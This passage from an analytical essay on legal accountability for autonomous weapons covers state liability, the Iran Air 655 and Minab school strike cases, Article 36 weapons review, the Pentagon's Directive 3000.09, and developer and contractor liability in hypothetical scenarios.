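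This would impose the kind of cost that Anderson and Waxman's 2017 premise requires. It would also be a real change in international law. Crootof quotes Anderson's own declaration in the litigation over Agent Orange, the herbicide used in the Vietnam War, that international law "does not generally provide for civil liability", even for individuals. States can already claim compensation from one another, but Crootof considers the procedures for doing so relatively undeveloped.

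States have accepted liability without fault before. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is absolutely liable for damage it causes on the ground. The Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars in 1981 after a nuclear-powered satellite scattered debris there. But Crootof cites a study of cross-border environmental damage which found that states had negotiated more than a dozen civil liability treaties, few of which had entered into force. Governments that use autonomous weapons would have even less reason to accept such liability.

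The 2016 proposal covers violations of the law, so it could still leave out a reasonable mistake if such a mistake is not a violation. In a later article also titled *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) points out that no one is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians it injures, and proposes that states pay for that too. This wider scheme would compensate more victims, but it comes closer to the no-fault fund that Docherty rejects, because paying would no longer imply that the state had done wrong.

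### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iranian airliner on its way to Dubai. All 290 people on board died, 66 of them children. The ship's Aegis combat system tracks aircraft and can fire by itself in one of its modes.

This case is behind Anderson and Waxman's 2012 warning about trusting machines, though they misdated it to the early 1980s. They attributed the error to a mistaken identification by Aegis, while noting that it was not in automatic firing mode. The US Navy's inquiry found instead that Aegis had worked as designed and that its data showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members under stress reported that it was descending towards the ship. The case is therefore better evidence of how people misread machines in combat than of a machine choosing the wrong target.

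No one stood trial. The inquiry led to a recommendation that one officer receive a letter of censure, but the defence secretary rejected the recommendation. The captain later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, for his service in command of the ship. Relatives of the dead sued in the United States, but the courts barred the claim because it arose from combat.

Iran could bring a claim against the United States before the International Court of Justice under civil aviation treaties, although the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. Iran filed its case in 1989, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States agreed to pay 131.8 million dollars to end this and other claims, including 61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians killed. It expressed deep regret but did not admit legal liability.

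Anderson can point out that the state paid even though no individual was held accountable, and that humans made the decision. But the families waited more than seven years, and the court never ruled on whether the attack was unlawful. The whole settlement was also not a large cost for the state, at roughly an eighth of the ship's price. If these are the "sanctions and pressures" that are supposed to keep armies within the law, the case is weak evidence that they work.

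### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter post that summarises a Bloomberg investigation.

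American forces were using Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, which reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) that Dario Amodei said a human makes the final decision, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike. If a person approved the target, the strike was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, but it still tests how a state answers when software has helped to choose a target.

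The state's answer so far is incomplete. An inquiry into the Iran school strike opened in March and interviewed service members involved, but the military delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to CNN reporting cited in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July, American lawmakers called for the findings to be published (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). According to Erfan, Bloomberg's sources said in September that the unreleased review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November (Newsweek, November 2026,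 *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

Attribution is simple here because American forces fired the missiles, so the argument would be about breach. Even if those who approved the strike honestly took the school for a military target, relying on old images when newer ones were available could violate the duty to take feasible precautions. Pacholska cites the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz as an example of how failing to take precautions can make an unintended attack on civilians a violation. Pacholska also notes that it is unsettled whether wrong intelligence from an AI system is a mistake of fact or a technical error, a question the Minab strike could raise.

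Iran would need a court to decide any of this, and the aviation treaties it invoked in 1989 do not cover a school. The state that might be responsible also holds most of the evidence. That is a serious weakness in relying on states to answer for themselves, although a prosecutor trying an individual officer would need the same records.

### The state in version B

Version B is the unforeseen failure in the desert. The commander's decision to send out the vehicle is attributable to the state, so whether the state is responsible depends on whether it breached an obligation.

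If the rule against attacking civilians is objective, the state broke it and owes reparation. If reasonable mistakes are lawful, the state would argue that it had tested the vehicle and kept it away from civilians. The families' best reply would be Pacholska's point about verification. If a person could feasibly have looked at the target before the vehicle fired, the lack of that check could itself be a breach.

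The state might also call the failure a malfunction. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, an event beyond the state's control that excuses it, but that an overlooked design fault can make the state responsible because it has a duty to review new weapons. A broken sensor would be a mechanical malfunction, while software that ran exactly as written and still selected the wrong target looks more like a design fault.

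State responsibility therefore may not close the gap in version B. If the state can show a reasonable mistake or a true malfunction, it owes the families nothing, though it might choose to pay them. Crootof's 2022 scheme would require it to pay.

If the failure happens again, the state is in a worse position than the commander. Suppose one unit had reported the fault but headquarters never passed the warning on. The next commander would be as innocent as the first, and a criminal court might find nobody to convict. A tribunal judging the state could still find that the army as a whole had failed to take a feasible precaution, so Anderson's approach can assign responsibility here even if criminal law cannot.

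### What the UN talks have agreed

Governments have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, though they had not agreed on a definition of the weapons. One is that humans must retain responsibility because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and another is that there should be a responsible chain of human command and control.

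The expert group's 2022 report, which Pacholska quotes, states more directly that a state is responsible for all its internationally wrongful acts involving such weapons, and that the people who plan and conduct attacks must comply with humanitarian law. This supports Anderson's claim that existing law already places responsibility on the state. But the statement about state responsibility covers only wrongful acts, so it does not settle whether the deaths in version B would count. It also does not provide a court or fund for the families.

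In 2023 the treaty's members asked the group to draft elements of a possible instrument and to report to their review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so any rule that makes states pay even when they are not at fault would need the agreement of the governments most likely to have to pay.

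## Fixing responsibility before the weapon is used

Anderson and his co-authors want responsibility to rest partly on decisions made before anyone uses a weapon. This design-stage accountability falls on the people who specify, build, test, review and approve the weapon. With the hypothetical vehicle, people had decided what it should recognise, how to test it and where the army could send it long before it killed anyone.

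Anderson and Waxman argued in 2012 for starting legal review early in a weapon's development. If lawyers first see the weapon when it is finished, the engineers have settled the design, the government has spent the money and national prestige may be at stake, so the review tends to justify what already exists.

### Six decisions and who makes them

Across their texts, Anderson and his co-authors describe six kinds of decision that affect whom the weapon will hit, but they seldom say whom to blame if a decision goes wrong. The last column of the table therefore lists the people who do the work, since an inquiry could ask them to explain it.

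| Stage | Decision | Who could answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the weapon is for and which legal duties its design must meet | The military buyer, its lawyers and the developer |
| Measurable requirements | How often it may pick a wrong target, and in what conditions | Engineers and test officials |
| Legal review | Whether the law forbids it in some or all uses | Defence ministry lawyers |
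| Approval | Which environments it may enter | The officials who sign |
| Training | What operators must know about its limits | The service that trains them |
| Mission settings | How sure it must be before firing, and when it must hold fire | The commander and operators |

Anderson and colleagues want lawyers who know weapons reviews to work with private engineers, starting at the specification stage. They also want the lawyers to talk to soldiers, who know where the army will use the system and what its operators can realistically do.

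Turning the law into engineering requirements is harder. For Anderson and colleagues, the requirements must be "testable, quantifiable, measurable, and reasonable," a standard they borrow from a 2008 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body. Engineers can at least partly meet this standard for the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters, because they can count errors. But to be 95% confident that the invented vehicle's error rate in the desert is no worse than 1 in 500, testers would need about 1,500 independent identifications without a mistake, and they would still learn little about its error rate in villages.

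Proportionality is much harder to program. A programmer would have to assign values to targets and to categories of people, estimate the likely harm, and compare the balance with some threshold for "excessive" harm. There is no accepted formula for this, and Anderson and Waxman said in the Hoover essay that engineers were a long way from managing it in places full of civilians. They expected responsible states to give early systems fixed rules instead. For example, a weapon might have to hold fire or ask a human whenever it detected a person within a set distance of the target. Such a rule is stricter than the law and easier to test, but someone still has to choose the distance.

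Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to conduct a legal review to determine whether the law would prohibit a new weapon "in some or all circumstances". A weapon is unlawful in itself if by its nature it is indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering, or if nobody can control its harmful effects. Few weapons fail these tests, and Anderson and colleagues argue that autonomy alone would not make one fail. For an autonomous weapon, it is more useful to ask where its use would be lawful, and a reviewer needs test results to answer that. The United States and Israel are not parties to the protocol but have long run similar reviews.

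Article 36 does not require a state to publish its findings. Anderson and Waxman say that Pentagon lawyers rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s and, reportedly, some cyber weapons more recently, but their source is their own interviews. They accept that the United States cannot publish most test results, but they want it to share the results with allies and be as open as possible about its procedures and metrics. They also made this case to general readers in The New Republic's *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S* (2013). In 2017 they asked how the existing review system had failed. That is a fair question for people who want a new treaty, but outsiders can hardly answer it while the findings stay secret.

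The armed forces are responsible for training and settings. Anderson and Waxman warn that a weapon under human supervision becomes autonomous in effect if its operators lack the time or training to intervene, so whoever certifies the supervision should be responsible for ensuring they have both. Choosing the settings means choosing between risks, since a vehicle that requires 99% certainty before firing will hit fewer civilians than one that requires 90%, but will also let more attackers through.

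### Three tiers of rules

In the 2014 article, Anderson and colleagues propose rules at three levels. At the top level, states would eventually agree on an international instrument confirming that existing law governs these weapons, that they are not inherently illegal, and that states must review them. It would not impose a ban or a moratorium. It might also require a "kill switch", a way for the weapon to disable itself, or a minimum standard for its sensors. It could be a treaty or something like the *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law of cyber warfare that experts wrote for a NATO-accredited centre.

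At the national level, each state would write its own rules and publish its general policy but keep sensitive details secret. The third tier consists of defence companies, which need to know what not to build, and armed forces, which write the operating procedures and rules of engagement. Anderson and colleagues want work on all three tiers to proceed together, because often only engineers and soldiers understand the practical problems.

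Accountability would depend mostly on the national rules. The international instrument would largely record practices that states had already adopted, and companies and armed forces would mainly carry out rules set at higher tiers. Anderson and colleagues do not attach a penalty to any tier.

### The Pentagon's directive

Their example of a national rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires training for operators and testing for unexpected behaviour in complex conditions.

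The US Defense Department's directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary responsible for research at the first stage and the one responsible for acquisition at the second. This is roughly what Anderson has in mind, since investigators would know which officials approved the weapon. But the directive exempts several kinds of supervised defensive system, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews for urgent military need. The directive is also only internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without Congress, and it gives victims no right to sue.

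In July 2026, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the department's definitions, which were apparently still in use. Tan wrote that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. The definition matters because a system that falls outside it can avoid the senior reviews.

Meanwhile the government has been trying to acquire weapons faster. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to address an acquisition system that lags behind the technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). In November he reissued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approval processes for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). By early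 December the new command had near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is unclear how these changes will affect the directive's reviews. Buying weapons faster need not weaken them, but testing takes time, and managers whose programme is behind schedule have a reason to cut it.

### Code as evidence

Anderson and Waxman think machines could make some judgments easier to examine. In 2013 they wrote that programmers would face hard value judgments, which others might scrutinise closely because they would be "documented in computer code rather than individual minds." A year earlier, in the footnote where they predicted that courts would demand the code, they expected the commander's good-faith discretion to become a "hotly and routinely contested legal area." They were thinking of civil claims for damages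 as well as war crimes trials.

The argument works well for values that a person set directly. If the software let the vehicle fire whenever the confidence score for a target reached 90%, a court could ask who chose that threshold, what the tests had shown and why 95% was not feasible.

It works less well for anything the machine learned from data, because no line of code specifies what makes a person look like a fighter. Investigators could still study the training data, the test reports and the sensor recordings from the day of the strike, which could show whether the developers had been careless even if nobody could say why the machine fired. But the army would have to keep the records and hand them over, and Human Rights Watch expects governments to resist by calling the technology a state secret.

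### Machines that nobody can fully explain

Anderson and colleagues concede in the 2014 article that some systems may be too complex for anyone to predict what they will do, follow their reasoning as it happens, or even reconstruct their behaviour afterwards. They do not think this changes much, and return to their point that soldiers need not understand how their equipment works internally.

That is a good answer for the operator but a weaker one for the people who built and approved the weapon. When an ordinary missile malfunctions, the soldier may not know why, but an engineer can often find out. If the system learned from data, perhaps nobody can explain the failure. That makes it harder to hold those people accountable, because an inquiry has to connect the deaths to something a particular person did or failed to do.

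Testing can make up for part of this. Regulators approve medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show how often they help and harm. A reviewer could approve a weapon the same way if it were tested in conditions like those where the army would use it. In 2025, Bo doubted that accuracy on test data would carry over to a new war. That doubt applies here because an enemy will try to look like whatever the machine ignores. Anderson and colleagues quote a 2014 report by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which found no standard methods for testing autonomous systems.

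If the developer retrains the vehicle on new data after its approval, the earlier 1,500 trials were run on a different system, and the testers must repeat at least some of them. If the vehicle keeps learning in the field, no review can cover the version that eventually fires. The 2014 answer is therefore unconvincing for a weapon that changes after approval, though it is reasonable for fixed software used in conditions like those of the tests.

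### Programmers and manufacturers

Even when an inquiry traces a death to bad design, the designer may not be criminally liable. In 2017, while setting out the accountability objection, Anderson and Waxman wrote that holding programmers criminally liable for the machine's errors is "not satisfactory". Some negligence in design might be gross enough to deserve criminal punishment. But a design defect is a concept from civil product liability and does not correspond to a war crime. They do not go on to dispute this part of the objection.

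That leaves civil suits, which Human Rights Watch expects to fail, at least in the United States. A suit is slow and expensive and needs expert witnesses, and all of this is harder for a family living far from the country that used the weapon. The government's own immunity would block most claims against the military. The manufacturer has two protections of its own:

- **Government specifications.** A contractor is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon conformed to them, and the contractor did not deliberately conceal a known danger. This rule defeated a suit over a helicopter crash that killed a serviceman.
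- **Combat.** Contractors also share the military's immunity for wartime activities. Courts applied this to the maker of the air-defence system on the USS *Vincennes*, and to the maker of a missile that hit friendly forces near the border between Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

The rule on specifications creates a problem for Anderson's proposal. He wants military lawyers and operators closely involved in the design, but the more the government shapes the specifications, the easier it is for the contractor to claim immunity. A contractor that sold an off-the-shelf product would have less protection.

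If a family got past immunity, it would still have to prove a defect. Courts can sometimes infer a manufacturing defect from the failure itself, as when a car's brakes stop working. But a dead civilian does not prove that a weapon failed, because the law of armed conflict permits some incidental deaths. Courts also do not seem to have applied this doctrine to software. The family could argue instead that the design was defective. One test is whether the product was as safe as ordinary consumers expect, and American courts have found even airbags and cruise control too complicated for it. Under the other test, courts weigh a product's risks against its benefits. The manufacturer would argue that the weapon protects soldiers, and at first there would be few similar weapons to compare it with.

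Human Rights Watch's 2015 analysis covers only American law, so it does not show that suits would fail everywhere. But the group argues that victims who cannot succeed in the United States, which is known for being plaintiff-friendly, are unlikely to do better in other countries.

A no-fault scheme would avoid the problem of proof, because families would only have to show that the weapon had harmed them. Governments use such schemes for products that are risky but valuable to society, and Human Rights Watch doubts that autonomous weapons belong in that group. Its main objection is that such a scheme assigns no blame. That is true, but it is a poor reason to withhold the money, because a state could compensate every family and still investigate the developer.

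### The developer in version C

In version C, the commander stayed within the terms of the approval, but the developer had skipped a test that would have shown the fault. The developer, not the commander, did something wrong, and the omission should be easy to find if the contract required the test and the army kept the file.

A war crimes charge would almost certainly fail, because skipping a test is not the same as intending to attack civilians. But if the company had told the Pentagon that it ran the test, the managers responsible could be prosecuted for making a false statement. The company could also owe the government three times what the government lost, under the False Claims Act. The managers could then be punished for deceiving the Pentagon, but not for the six deaths, and none of the money would have to go to the families.

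The families' own suit would be difficult. They could argue that a vehicle without the required test did not conform to its specifications. The company could reply that it had not hidden a known danger, because without the test it did not know of the fault. Even if the families won that argument, the immunity for combat would probably end the case.

Responsibility also extends beyond the company. A reviewer who approved the vehicle without noticing the missing result failed to properly carry out the review that Article 36 requires, and so did any senior official who signed without asking for that result. Their superiors could discipline or dismiss them. The state would find it harder to call the failure an unforeseeable malfunction, because its own review should have caught the problem.

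All of this depends on somebody having required the test. If the contract never mentioned it, the developer would have broken no promise by skipping it, and the file would look complete. Investigators would then have to ask whether the people who wrote the specification should have thought of it. If the file also stayed secret, the families could not tell version C from version B.
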